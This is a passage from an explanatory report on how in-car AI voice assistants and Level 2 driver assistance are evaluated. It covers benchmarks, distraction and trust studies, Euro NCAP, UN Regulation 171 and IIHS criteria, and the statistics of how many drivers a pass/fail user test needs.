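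Other researchers have automated the search for errors. In *Automated Factual Benchmarking for In-Car Conversational Systems using Large Language Models*, Giebisch, Friedl and colleagues (2025) used language models to check an assistant's answers against the car's manual. Wrong answers can leave drivers with a mistaken idea of how a feature works, since an owner may ask the assistant about lane centring instead of reading the manual. In *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants*, Negi, Sorokin and colleagues (2026) tested longer conversations with an industrial assistant. A simulated user that followed deliberate strategies exposed almost three times as many types of failure per conversation as an unguided one.

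### Why the better model may not be safer

An invented comparison shows why a model score is not enough. For every 100 requests, Assistant A gives four false confirmations and Assistant B gives eight. Assistant A shows nothing on the screen, and drivers notice only one of its four. Assistant B displays the actual state of the car after each request, and drivers notice six of its eight:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
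|---|---|---|
| False confirmations per 100 requests | 4 | 8 |
| Noticed by drivers | 1 | 6 |
| Unnoticed | 3 | 2 |

Assistant A would score higher on a benchmark, but its drivers end up with more false beliefs about their cars. Assistant B's drivers have more errors to deal with and may look at the screen more, so B isn't necessarily the better product. A carmaker would need both the benchmark and a user test to choose between them.

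### Distraction

Distraction was the main concern with in-car voice systems long before language models. In experiments, people who talk while driving react more slowly to hazards, whether to a passenger or on the phone. But large studies of everyday driving have not found more crashes during conversations. Drivers may compensate by slowing down, leaving a bigger gap to the car ahead or pausing the conversation when traffic gets difficult.

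In *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*, Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini Live, a conversational version of Google's assistant, with 32 drivers on public roads. The drivers asked it single questions and had longer conversations with it. For comparison, they made hands-free calls, followed directions on a screen and did a difficult memory task. The researchers measured mental workload with a detection response task, in which the driver responds to a repeated signal. A driver who is thinking hard about something else responds more slowly or misses the signal.

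Talking to Gemini Live was about as demanding as a hands-free call. It took more mental effort than following directions and less than the memory task, and the effort did not increase as conversations went on. Glances away from the road averaged well under the two-second American limit. Monk and colleagues conclude that the results support the safe use of such assistants in cars. (Two of the five researchers work for Google.)

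The study is good evidence that an ordinary conversation with this assistant is no more demanding than a phone call. Concluding that it is safe also relies on the finding that calls don't increase crashes. But drivers who compensate by slowing down may be less able to do so when a Level 2 system controls their speed. Correcting the assistant's mistakes may also take more effort than ordinary conversation. A distraction test should therefore include requests that go wrong, and measure workload and glances while the driver sorts them out.

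### Trust and noticing errors

People can like an assistant that doesn't work very well. In the exploratory study *ChatGPT on the Road* (2025), drivers rated an assistant favourably even though its help was sometimes partial or imperfect. The researchers warn that a false answer could distract a driver or lead to an unsafe decision.

Other user studies have taken place in parked cars. *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab* (2026) describes two, with 30 and 21 participants, who sat in the driver's seat and used assistants based on language models. In a parked car, researchers can safely observe how people phrase their requests, but not whether someone in traffic would notice a wrong reply. Two participants who make the same request may also get different results, because a model's behaviour varies between attempts, so researchers who want every participant to encounter the same error have to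 script it.

Noticing an assistant's errors may not make people more sceptical of it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments with general-purpose assistants in which false claims persuaded people less often than true ones. But without feedback on who was right, people given false claims later trusted their assistant as much as those given true ones. The researchers suggest that people need outside confirmation of an error before they lower their opinion of the assistant.

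Drivers can quickly tell whether the assistant has carried out some actions, but not others. If it claims to have closed a window, Anna can hear that the window is still open. If it claims to have sent a message or changed a warning setting, she may not find out for days that it didn't. A tester should include both kinds of action, because a driver who catches every false claim about windows may still miss all those about settings.

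Hardin cites a review which found that agents with human-like features increase drivers' over-reliance on automated driving functions. Hardin proposes an experiment with assistants that have no, partial or full connection to the driving system. Some participants would learn during the drive how close the connection was, and the researcher would compare their trust and sense of risk before and after. Asking participants to predict the car's behaviour would also be useful.

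A fluent assistant could also make people expect better driving. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) adds that a good conversation after a driving failure could restore a driver's acceptance before the driving has improved. To test this, it recommends varying the quality of the advice and the quality of the driving separately. Researchers would then look at which tasks drivers later hand over and how closely they monitor them, as well as how they rate the system.

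### Euro NCAP's check of voice, touch and physical controls

Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) has 30 points, of which 25 are for driver monitoring and five are for "General Vehicle Controls". These five depend on how the driver operates each function:

| Acceptable control | Examples |
|---|---|
| Physical control in an expected place | Indicators, horn, hazard lights, setting the cruise control speed |
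| Physical control or a touch control that is always available | Temperature, volume, windows, switching driver assistance on and off |
| Either of these, or a touchscreen menu with no more than two steps | Seat heating, air recirculation |
| Voice, with a dedicated button and an alternative control | Calling a contact, choosing a song, setting a destination |

A touch control away from the steering wheel generally has to measure at least 10 by 10 mm, with 4 mm between it and the next. A car earns a group's points only if every function in the group passes. The three groups that include voice commands (audio, calling and navigation) are worth half a point each, or 5% of the total.

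Under Euro NCAP's *General Vehicle Controls Test Procedure* (2025), a member of the laboratory's staff tests voice control by reading out seven phrases in their native language, such as a request for directions to the nearest petrol station. The car is online and normally standing still. Euro NCAP has published the possible phrases, along with the songs, addresses and contact names for each laboratory, so a carmaker can try them all beforehand. If the staff can't find a control, they consult the carmaker's information or the owner's manual.

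These requirements should help drivers. A fixed temperature button lets Anna reverse a spoken change without talking to the assistant again, and the rule on cruise control means she never has to set her speed by voice. But the laboratory does not test impossible or ambiguous requests, false confirmations or corrections. It also assesses only the best-scoring control for each function. A car could therefore get full marks for its driver assistance buttons even if its assistant switched off lane centring after mishearing a passenger.

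### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell drivers less about an AI assistant than drivers need to know. Under Article 50, companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies this duty from 2 August 2026. A carmaker could argue that the exception covers someone who presses a voice button on the steering wheel, but the argument would be weaker for a very human-sounding assistant that starts a conversation by itself.

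Article 50 also requires providers to mark synthetic speech and text as artificial in a machine-detectable form, a requirement originally due to apply from the same date. Neither duty requires a carmaker to show whether the assistant has carried out a command or how to reverse it. The Act leaves high-risk AI in the safety components of approved vehicles largely to vehicle law, so an assistant that became part of the driving system might fall outside Article 50.

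### Testing correction and undoing

Few studies appear to examine how real drivers correct and undo an assistant's actions. CAR-bench cannot replace such studies. It counts a wrong change to the car as a failure even if the assistant later corrects it, so its scores don't measure how easily people recover from errors. Kirmayr and colleagues reasonably chose this rule because unexpected movements could distract the driver.

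A researcher could study this in a simulator or on a closed track by mixing scripted errors with correct responses. A participant, Anna, might say "Call Jan" and hear "Calling Jen". The researcher would record whether she cancelled the call before it connected, how many attempts she needed and whether she used her voice or a button. Later she might ask the assistant to stop a beeping noise, which is the seat-belt reminder set off by a bag on the back seat, and the assistant would switch off the lane departure warning instead. The beeping would continue, so she would probably realise that something had gone wrong. The researcher would record whether she also discovered that the lane departure warning was off and turned it back on.

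Undoing is harder when one request has several effects. In the air-conditioning example, the assistant also closed two windows. If Anna then says "Undo that", she may expect her window to return to 25% open and her passenger's to open fully, but the assistant may turn off only the air conditioning. Suppose 90 of 100 drivers get the air conditioning off, but only 30 get the windows back to where they were. A researcher who checked only the air conditioning would report a 90% success rate, even though 70% of drivers had failed to restore the car's earlier settings.

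Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. CAR-bench's rules require the assistant to ask for confirmation before taking them, which helps only if the driver listens to the question. The researcher could have the assistant ask, "Shall I send this to Jen?" when the driver had said Jan, and count how many drivers say yes. Drivers who have already approved 20 correct messages may well answer out of habit, so the error should come late in the session.

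Throughout the test, the researcher would compare the driver's steering, speed and glances with those on a similar stretch of road driven without a task. A driver who restored every setting but drifted out of the lane in the process would not pass. Half of the drivers could have a physical undo button and the other half only their voices, to test whether the button makes corrections quicker or less distracting. At the end, the researcher would ask each driver which functions were on and check the answers against the car's settings, since a driver may wrongly believe that a warning is active again.

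## What do checklist assessments establish, and what do they miss?

Checklist assessments establish that a car gives its driver certain information, warnings and controls, and that these work when a trained person tries them, but not that ordinary drivers notice or understand the information. The authorities that approve cars under UN rules, Euro NCAP and IIHS can all assess a Level 2 system without asking any ordinary drivers what the car is doing.

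Checklist assessments still have a lot of influence because carmakers need official approval to sell these systems in countries that apply the UN rules, and a good rating helps them sell more cars.

### Documents, features and performance

In a document check, the assessor reads material such as the owner's manual or an advertisement. In a feature check, the assessor confirms that the car has a particular feature, such as an icon that stays visible. In a performance test, a laboratory measures the car's behavior, such as how long it keeps steering after someone covers a sensor.

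| | UN Regulation 171 | Euro NCAP | IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document check | List of all messages to the driver | System name, handbook | None among its seven criteria |
| Feature check | Signals for "active" and "stand-by" | Status icon in the driver's line of sight | Driver has to start or confirm lane changes |
| Performance test | Response to a stationary vehicle | Effort needed to steer | Time lane centring takes to resume after the driver steers |

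Performance tests give the firmest results, but the performance they measure is the car's.

### Mode awareness in UN Regulation 171

Regulation 171 requires carmakers to have strategies to ensure that drivers know which mode the system is in and don't rely on it too much. UNECE explains in the introduction that the better a system works, the more drivers are likely to trust it and the less they may supervise it.

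Under paragraph 5.1.2, a carmaker demonstrates that it has done this by meeting the rules in paragraph 5.5.4 on driver information, monitoring and warnings. The car must show whether the system is active or on stand-by. It must also signal any limit it has reached or detected ahead, any failure and any action the driver needs to take. The signals must be clear and timely, and drivers must be able to tell the Level 2 display from that of any automated driving system in the same car.

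These rules are sensible, but they mostly concern the first of the five steps from signal to action. Anna's car could give every required signal, and she could still miss or misread one. The carmaker would still have met the approval requirements for mode awareness.

The wording of a rule affects how an authority checks it. If a rule begins "the system shall", the car must comply in every relevant test. If it contains "shall be designed to", the authority mainly assesses the design, because the requirement is hard to verify by testing. UNECE uses the second wording for driver understanding, requiring messages to be "designed to actively encourage" drivers to understand the system's state, its abilities and their own tasks. An authority can therefore approve a display based on how the carmaker intended it to work.

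Carmakers must also provide free, plain-language information in addition to the manual. It must cover the system's limits, its modes and the meaning of each message, without misleading customers about the level of automation. Carmakers need a strategy to encourage drivers to look at this information, such as a regular notice when they switch the system on. But according to paragraph 15 of the introduction, neither the regulation nor an authority can guarantee that drivers review and understand it.

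### Does approval require a test with drivers?

Annex 3 of the regulation covers the audit of the carmaker's documents and design. The carmaker supplies part of the owner's manual, a list of messages, and a description of how it encourages drivers to understand the system's limits. It must also supply evidence that its driver monitoring and warnings are effective. That evidence could come from a user test, but the annex doesn't specify a method.

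The authority then checks situations that are critical for the display, the monitoring and the driver's ability to control the car when the system reaches a limit. It does not have to use ordinary drivers in any of these checks.

The authority must conduct or witness the track and public-road tests in Annex 4. The tests of how the system behaves exclude the driver's influence, so nobody may correct the steering. This suits a test of whether the car responds to a stationary vehicle. To claim that the car has such an ability, the carmaker must show that it behaves as required in at least 90% of the corresponding tests. The regulation doesn't set a minimum percentage of drivers who must understand a warning.

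A fifth annex, on virtual testing, does define "driver-in-the-loop" tests, in which a person uses the system in a simulator. But virtual testing is optional, and a carmaker that chooses it can use other kinds of virtual test instead.

Anna's car might well gain approval. UNECE allows a Level 2 system to temporarily provide only speed control. When lane centring detects that it has passed a limit, the car must notify the driver immediately, but the signal can be visual, audible or haptic (such as a vibration), as the circumstances require. A carmaker could argue that a grey icon is enough on a straight road, but an authority could reject that argument because signals must also be timely and unambiguous.

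The system must produce a sound or vibration when it has reached a limit, the driver is not steering and a front tyre starts to cross a lane marking. At the roadworks, though, a camera that can no longer detect the markings may miss the crossing.

After approval, carmakers must report figures at least once a year, including how many serious crashes occurred, how often the car stopped because the driver was unresponsive, and how often the system deactivated itself. They do not have to report how often drivers misunderstood the mode or switched off lane centring by accident.

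### The 2026 amendments

A new version of the regulation, the 02 series of amendments, will let cars start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, according to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026). Drivers may take their hands off the wheel for this on motorways but must keep them on it elsewhere.

A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026. The countries that apply the UN's vehicle regulations adopted it in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). UN amendments normally go through a six-month notification period, so the new version was probably not yet in force in early December 2026. A United Nations (2025) notice about an earlier change to the regulation mentions the same period.

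The amendments don't appear to require a user test. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) summarises the late changes to the text, including revised track tests, new test conditions and a transitional date of 1 September 2029 for refusing some approvals, but does not mention any test of what drivers understand.

Some countries wanted more evidence before going further. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records that, at the January meeting, China's representative asked whether anyone had shown that the earlier versions were safe enough, and also asked about evaluations, surveys and feedback. Norway's representative raised a similar question.

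The chair of the task force replied that each new version adds uses and is not meant to correct safety defects in the previous one. This explains the amendments but does not answer the question about evidence. Norway welcomed the improvements to driver monitoring but worried that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres could bring Level 2 too close to automated driving. The working party's chair said it would welcome safety data from all delegations.

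China was following the UN rules closely while it developed its own standard for these systems. That standard, GB 47955-2026, takes effect in January 2027.

User tests would be especially useful for manoeuvres that the driver did not ask for. UNECE's original regulation already included a rule that the car should announce these at least three seconds ahead where possible. Three seconds is only slightly longer than the average takeover time in experiments. Level 2 drivers should already be watching the road, so they may react faster than people in takeover studies. But they first have to work out why the car is about to change lanes and whether it has missed something, such as a motorcycle coming up behind.

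### Euro NCAP's 100 points for driver engagement

Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) gives a separate score of up to 100 points for "Driver Engagement":

| Item | Points | How Euro NCAP assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| System name | 10 | Reads the name |
| Marketing | 5 | Reviews advertisements, brochures and websites |
| Quick start guide | 5 | Checks that it covers controls, use and limits (3 points) and can play on the car's screen (2) |
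| Handbook | 5 | Checks that it explains the system and its limits |
| Continuous status display | 20 | Checks its position, visibility and colour |
| Signals when assistance changes | 5 | Records them during a drive |
| Detecting hands on the wheel | 5 | Checks for reliable detection that doesn't depend on steering torque alone |
| Detecting distraction | 20 | Reviews the carmaker's dossier and makes spot checks |
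| Steering effort and response | 25 | Measures them on a track |

The first six items, worth half the points, cover names, materials and displays. Euro NCAP does not ask ordinary drivers what any of them means.

Anna's car could score 22.5 out of 25, or 90%, for a display whose silent grey icon did not make her aware that the car had stopped steering. The continuous display is worth 20 points: 10 for having a visual indicator in the driver's line of sight, five for keeping it on at all times and five for using green for assisted driving. Her icon could earn all 20, plus 2.5 for changing when assistance increases or decreases. The car would lose only the 2.5 points for a sound or vibration when assistance decreases.

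The 20 points for detecting distraction cover long glances away from the road, repeated short ones and phone use. A car can earn a four-point bonus, within the 20, if it stops offering assistance for the rest of the journey after about three distractions in half an hour. This gives the driver a reason to pay attention, but the car responds the same way whether or not the driver knows which functions are on.

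Euro NCAP also lets a car warn a distracted driver later when assistance is on. If the warning comes after three seconds in manual driving, it can come after up to 4.5 seconds with assistance, provided the car keeps the normal timing in at least one kind of critical situation. Carmakers may want the delay because drivers find frequent warnings annoying. But in the extra 1.5 seconds, a car at 100 km/h travels about 42 metres while its Level 2 driver, who is supposed to be supervising, is looking elsewhere.

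A carmaker can use the dossier to describe other ways of keeping drivers engaged and to provide evidence that they work. A user test would be good evidence, but Euro NCAP does not require one.

### How engagement limits the assistance score

Euro NCAP also gives up to 100 points for "Vehicle Assistance", which covers how well the car controls its speed and steering. The car's "Assistance Competence" score is the lower of its assistance and engagement scores. Euro NCAP then adds a score of up to 100 points for "Safety Backup", which includes collision avoidance and the response to blocked sensors. A total of 160 earns the top grade, "Very Good", and 140 earns "Good".

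This is a good principle. If people supervise less as a system improves, a more capable car needs to do more to keep them involved, and a carmaker should not be able to make up for weak engagement with better steering. But the limit is only as good as the engagement score. An invented car shows what can happen when its maker replaces a name containing "pilot" with one containing "assist":

| | "Pilot" name | "Assist" name |
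|---|---|---|
| Vehicle Assistance | 90 | 90 |
| Driver Engagement | 70 | 80 |
| Assistance Competence (the lower of the two) | 70 | 80 |
| Safety Backup | 85 | 85 |
| Total | 155 | 165 |
| Grade | Good | Very Good |

The new name raises the car's grade even though its displays, warnings and steering have not changed. The higher grade would be fair only if the name made drivers supervise better.

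Points on one item can also make up for points lost on another. Steering collaboration and monitoring each require at least half marks, but the status display does not, so a car with no points for its display could still score 75 for engagement.

### Does the name score track understanding?

Euro NCAP gives 10 points for a system name that includes a form of "assist" and 5 for a neutral name. A name that suggests more automation, with a word such as "auto" or "pilot", earns none.

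Eric Teoh's IIHS survey of product names gives this rule some support, since "Autopilot" misled more people about taking their hands off the wheel than any of the other four names. Those were Driving Assistant Plus, ProPILOT Assist, Super Cruise and Traffic Jam Assist, and three of them include a form of "assist".

The survey doesn't show that the word itself caused the difference. Autopilot was probably the most famous of the five, so people may have been thinking of news reports about Tesla. The name Super Cruise doesn't contain "assist", yet its figure was also lower than Autopilot's. Super Cruise also allows hands-free driving on some roads, so people who thought it was safe to let go of the wheel were at least partly right.

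The name ProPILOT Assist is hard to score because it contains both a word that earns 10 points and one that Euro NCAP doesn't want used.

The survey also recorded only first impressions. Owners have a handbook and experience on the road too, so the effect of the name may or may not fade with use. To test this, a researcher could give two groups the same car but call the system "Pilot" for one group and "Assist" for the other. After an hour's driving, both groups would predict what the car would do at faded lane markings. If they predicted equally well, it would be hard to justify giving the name four times as many points as the sound or vibration that could have alerted Anna.

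### The IIHS ratings

IIHS regards partial automation as a convenience feature and finds no evidence that it makes driving safer. Since March 2024, IIHS has rated how well these systems guard against misuse and inattention. For a good rating, a system must monitor both gaze and hands, give visual and audible warnings, and stop the car if the driver does not respond. It must also be unusable when automatic emergency braking or lane departure protection is switched off.

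By January 2026, the table of ratings listed 14 systems, on cars from the 2021 to 2024 model years. One was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor. Four of them show how different the individual ratings can be:

| System | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Criteria rated poor, out of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | 0 |
| GM Super Cruise | Marginal | Poor | Good | 3 |
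| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | Acceptable | Good | 1 |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist 2.0 | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | 1 |

The criteria do not all count equally, because Super Cruise had three poor ratings but did better overall than two systems that had only one each. BlueCruise got its poor rating because drivers can use it with other safety features switched off. Ford's two systems had the best driver monitoring of the 14, but the overall rating does not show this.

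The low ratings are evidence that many systems had weak safeguards. They do not show that drivers of a system rated marginal understand it better than drivers of one rated poor, because none of the seven criteria measures what drivers believe about the system.

The assessments also disagree about good design. IIHS wants drivers to start or confirm every automated lane change, whereas the new UN rules let the car start one. Euro NCAP gives adaptive cruise control three points if it resumes automatically and 1.5 if the driver has to act first. IIHS marks systems down if they resume after a long stop or while the driver is looking away. A carmaker could probably satisfy both bodies by letting the car resume automatically only after short stops and only when the driver is attentive. But drivers would then have to learn a more complicated rule, and neither body checks whether they have learned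 it.

### Expert checklists for displays

Human-factors specialists have their own checklists, which cover display design in more detail. Naujoks and colleagues (2019) published one for automated cars, based on design guidelines. Experts use the system and judge, for example, whether it always shows the current mode, prevents accidental activation and uses sounds that attract attention without startling the driver. Schömig and colleagues (2020) described a workshop where specialists tried the checklist in production cars with partial automation and discussed how to improve it.

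An expert can find poor colour contrast or an ambiguous symbol in an afternoon, early enough for the carmaker to fix it. A user test needs participants and a working prototype or simulation.

To know whether a checklist can replace a user test, researchers would have to compare their results for the same designs. Suppose 20 displays go through both. Twelve pass the checklist, and drivers understand nine of those. Eight fail it, and drivers understand three of those. The two methods therefore agree on 9 + 5 = 14 of the 20 displays. That level of agreement would be useful for choosing which designs to develop further. But drivers would misunderstand a quarter of the displays that passed, which is too many for a final safety check.

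The Gothenburg road study suggests that the two methods may not always agree. An expert would probably have preferred the more explicit display, but the study found no sign that that display reduced mode confusion.

### The case for checklists

Failing a checklist is much stronger evidence than passing one, because driver skill cannot make up for a missing signal. If a car does not signal that lane centring has stopped, researchers do not need to run a driver study to find out whether people notice the signal.

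Checklists are also cheap and repeatable. Two inspectors should agree on whether an icon is always visible or a guide mentions the system's limits, whereas two user tests may give different results because the participants differ. Repeatability makes checklist rules easier to enforce. If an authority refuses approval because a required warning is absent, the carmaker cannot blame the result on an unusual group of participants.

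The biggest advantage of checklist assessments may be in testing rare faults. For the Safety Backup score, Euro NCAP has the laboratory cover each of the system's sensors in turn. The laboratory does this before the car starts, while the car is moving with assistance off, and while assistance is on. For cameras and lidar (a laser sensor), it repeats the tests with half the view covered.

A car with five sensors would have 15 combinations to test, even without the half-covered tests. A driver is fully surprised only by the first fault, so a user test with 20 new drivers for each combination would need 300 people. A laboratory can test all 15 with one car and a small team. Under the UN regulation, authorities must likewise simulate a fault in at least one component and check that the tests cover the information the driver receives.

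However, the sensor test has generous limits. With assistance on, a car earns eight of the 10 points if it cancels assistance within two minutes of the sensor being covered, and the other two if it displays a visual warning within five minutes. The laboratory runs the test at low speed, but at 100 km/h a car would travel more than three kilometres in two minutes. The test also doesn't show whether drivers understand the warning or are ready to steer when the assistance stops.

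### Where a good score can mislead

People misuse checklists when they treat the presence of information as proof that drivers understand it. An inspector could have confirmed that the Mercedes-Benz in the IIHS videos had icons for lane centring without learning that untrained volunteers struggled to interpret them.

Checking features separately can also miss problems that arise when they are combined. Suppose Anna's carmaker uses the same chime to signal that lane centring has stopped and to remind drivers to hold the wheel. Each use passes its own check. When Anna hears the chime at the roadworks, she rests her hands on the wheel and thinks she has responded correctly, much as two of the Gothenburg drivers did. An authority applying the UN regulation could object to the shared chime, because signals must not cause confusion, but only if someone recognised that it was confusing.

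That is difficult for trained inspectors. Euro NCAP requires its test driver to stay attentive while assistance changes, so that the car doesn't withdraw assistance because the driver is distracted. This keeps the test fair, but the person recording the icon's change is watching for it, while Anna has no reason to look at the icon at that moment.

Carmakers also design for the items that earn points. A chime earns 2.5 points, and Euro NCAP recommends a volume between 50 and 90 decibels so that it doesn't startle or annoy the driver. A carmaker that wanted the points without customer complaints might choose the bottom of that range, but a 50-decibel chime could be hard to hear over road noise on a motorway. The carmaker could also earn two points by offering a video about the system's limits on the car's screen, even if no owner watched it.

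Even a design team acting in good faith will spend a limited budget on improvements that count towards the grade. If Euro NCAP gave points for the share of drivers who noticed that lane centring had stopped, the team would have reason to try several chimes and keep the one that worked.

### Software updates

A rating or approval applies to the car that the assessor examined, but carmakers can change a car's software after selling it. IIHS rated Tesla's two systems with software version 2023.7.10, which predated the changes in the December 2023 recall. The IIHS table still showed those ratings in January 2026.

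Under UNECE's rules for software updates, software that matters for approval must have an identifiable version, and the carmaker must notify the approval authority of any change to the approved vehicle type. The authority then decides whether the change is harmless, needs further tests or requires a new approval. It does not have to check whether existing owners know what has changed.

An update can make an owner's knowledge out of date even if it improves the car. Suppose Anna has learned over a year that lane centring often stops at roadworks, so she holds the wheel firmly there. An update then lets the camera detect most faded markings. After 20 trouble-free roadworks she relaxes her grip, and at the next one the markings are too faint for the new software to detect. The carmaker may have updated its website correctly, but Anna hasn't read about the system since she bought the car.

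A proposed supplement to the regulation's 01 series would add provisions on managing safety while cars are in use, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It would also clarify how to test systems whose algorithms do not follow fixed rules and may not behave identically each time. The supplement was due for a vote in November 2026. Its provisions could help authorities check that an updated car still behaves safely, but not whether its owners understand what has changed. A carmaker could get some idea of this by asking a sample of owners the same few questions about what the car will do, before and after each major update.

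## How many drivers must pass, and where should they be tested?

A user test can support a pass/fail decision about a car, but only with more drivers than most researchers recruit. If all 20 drivers in a test succeed at a task, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in seven. Testing also needs more than one setting, because researchers can safely stage a dangerous failure only in a simulator or on a closed track, while overconfidence may take months of ordinary driving to develop.

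### Setting the pass mark

A tester has to settle four things before the first driver arrives. For the bend where Anna's lane centring stops, they might be these:

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Drive for 30 minutes on a motorway with cruise control and lane centring on; lane centring then switches off before a bend |
| Critical error | A wheel crosses the lane marking, or a safety driver has to step in |
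| Population | People who have owned a car with these features for at least three months |
| Tolerated failure rate | No more than 5% of drivers |

The definition of a critical error can decide the result. Suppose that of 60 drivers tested, 50 stay in the lane, 7 cross the marking and recover, and 3 hit the barrier. The pass rate is 83% if crossing the marking counts as an error, and 95% if only a collision does. A tester who chose the definition after seeing the data could pick whichever one gave the result they wanted.

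Some of the 50 drivers may have stayed in the lane only out of habit, so a test of understanding needs a second criterion, such as whether drivers can correctly say afterwards which functions were on at the bend.

Deciding what failure rate to tolerate requires a judgement about harm that cannot be derived from statistics. If 100,000 cars each reach a bend like this once a year, a 5% failure rate means 5,000 failures a year and 1% means 1,000. Either number might be tolerable if most of those drivers drift briefly over the line on an empty road, but not if they hit another vehicle.

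### What a perfect score supports

Suppose that a share p of all drivers would pass. If n drivers chosen at random take the test, the chance that they all pass is p^n. A car that 80% of drivers can handle has only a 1% chance (0.8^20) of a perfect score with 20 drivers, so a perfect score is good evidence that the true pass rate is higher than that. By convention, researchers rule out any pass rate that would produce a perfect score less than 5% of the time. The lowest rate that remains is the one-sided 95% lower bound:

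p^n = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 drivers this is 0.05^(1/20) = 0.861, or about 86%. The same equation gives the number of drivers needed to demonstrate a chosen pass rate. For 95%, n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95) = 58.4, which means 59 drivers. A test that allows a failure or two needs many more:

| Pass rate to demonstrate | Drivers needed, no failures | One failure allowed | Two failures allowed |
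|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The tester has to choose a column before testing starts. Someone who plans for 59 drivers, sees one failure and then adds 34 more has given the car a second chance to pass, and the table's figures are calculated for only one.

The calculation also assumes that each result comes from a different driver. Testing 20 drivers three times each is less informative than testing 60 drivers once each, because the second and third failures no longer surprise the drivers.

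### The European 20-driver rule

Car engineers use "controllability" to mean how well people can prevent harm when a system fails. ISO 26262, the international standard for faults in cars' electrical and electronic systems, has three main controllability classes. A hazard is in class C1 if at least 99% of drivers can usually avoid harm, in C2 if at least 90% can, and in C3 if fewer can. Engineers combine the class with the severity of the possible injuries and the frequency of the situation to decide how strict the hardware and software requirements must be. A carmaker that can show good controllability may therefore face less strict requirements.

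The usual sample size comes from RESPONSE, a series of European projects that produced a voluntary code of practice for driver assistance. *RESPONSE 2* (Becker, Brockmann and colleagues, 2004) was preparatory work for the code, edited by employees and contractors of Ford, BMW, Audi and DaimlerChrysler. The 2009 version of the code requires at least 20 valid data sets per scenario in a test with ordinary drivers. Under ISO 26262, the result is adequate evidence for class C2 if all 20 drivers pass.

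The definition of class C2 requires 90%, but 20 passes out of 20 support only about 86% (the standard gives 85%). A carmaker would need 29 drivers, all passing, to demonstrate 90%. According to the standard, a test for class C1 may not be feasible because it would need so many people.

Twenty drivers is a minimum, and engineers can combine the test with other evidence. The code also provides for expert reviews, but these have no numerical pass mark, as Galaske, Farid and Bengler point out in *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability*.

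### The American glance rule

NHTSA's voluntary 2013 guidelines on driver distraction use a more lenient rule for tasks such as entering a destination on a car's screen. In the main test, 24 people do the task in a driving simulator, and at least 21 have to stay within each of three limits. A driver's glances away from the road should average no more than two seconds and total no more than 12 seconds, and no more than 15% of them should last longer than two seconds.

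Twenty-one out of 24 is 87.5%, but with a sample this small it supports a true pass rate of only about 71%. The European and American rules therefore treat the same design very differently:

| True share of drivers who would pass | Chance of 20 out of 20 | Chance of at least 21 out of 24 | Chance of 59 out of 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 26% | Almost 0% |
| 90% | 12% | 79% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 36% | 97% | 5% |
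| 99% | 82% | Over 99% | 55% |

The American rule is reasonable for glances, because a driver who looks away slightly too long usually comes to no harm. But it would be a poor rule for Anna's bend, because a car that one in five drivers could not handle would pass about a quarter of the time.

A perfect-score rule, by contrast, often rejects good designs. With 59 drivers, even a design that 99% of people can handle fails almost half the time. A larger test that allows a few failures separates good designs from bad ones much better. With 124 drivers and two failures allowed, a 99% design passes 87% of the time, and a 95% design still passes only 5% of the time.

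### Repeated tests and excluded drivers

A carmaker can make a weak design look good by repeating the test. If 90% of drivers can handle a design, the chance of all 20 drivers in a test passing is 12%. If the carmaker runs up to five such tests with new drivers each time, the chance that all 20 pass in at least one of them rises to 48%. Even an honest team that makes a small, useless change to the display after each failed test will eventually see all 20 drivers pass and credit the last change. Assessors therefore need to see the failed tests as well.

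The word "valid" in the 20-driver rule also needs a careful definition. Suppose 21 people take the test and one drifts out of the lane while adjusting the radio. The researcher could exclude that driver for not following instructions and report 20 passes out of 20, even though drivers also adjust the radio on the road. Researchers should write the exclusion rules before the test, and the person who applies them should not know who failed.

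### Which drivers to recruit

A good overall result is weak evidence about any one group. If five of the 20 drivers are over 65 and all five pass, the lower bound on the pass rate for older drivers is 0.05^(1/5), or 55%. The American distraction guidelines call for six people in each of four age groups, the oldest of which is 55 and over. If all six people in a group pass, the lower bound for that group is still only 61%. To demonstrate a 90% pass rate among older drivers, a tester would need 29 of them, all of whom pass.

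The mix of new and experienced users can also affect the test result. Suppose that 95% of experienced owners and 75% of first-time users would get round Anna's bend. A sample that is 80% experienced owners would have an expected pass rate of 91%. The expected rate would be 79% among a rental company's customers, of whom perhaps 20% have used such a system.

First-time users are well suited to testing whether a display is confusing, but testing whether drivers come to rely on the car too much requires people who have seen it work hundreds of times. US government researchers have planned an on-road study that includes both owners and people with no experience of driver assistance, and will record how they respond when the system switches off on its own.

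Retesting drivers after some weeks can show what they have learned, but the length of the gap matters. The Department for Transport describes an American study in which six weeks of practice with Level 2 systems reduced drivers' workload on simple roads but not on more complex ones, such as a winding mountain highway. In the six-month study of new owners, knowledge of adaptive cruise control had not clearly improved by the end.

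After a software update, a tester should recruit existing owners separately from new buyers, because what the owners learned may be out of date. Comparing the two groups takes more people than testing one. A tester would need about 140 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between pass rates of 95% and 85%.

### Where to run the test

Each setting gives up something:

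| Setting | Realism | Control over events | Risk | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving simulator | No real danger and limited sense of motion | High | Very low | Low for each extra scenario once the simulator exists |
| Test track | Real car but little traffic | High | Low with soft obstacles | High |
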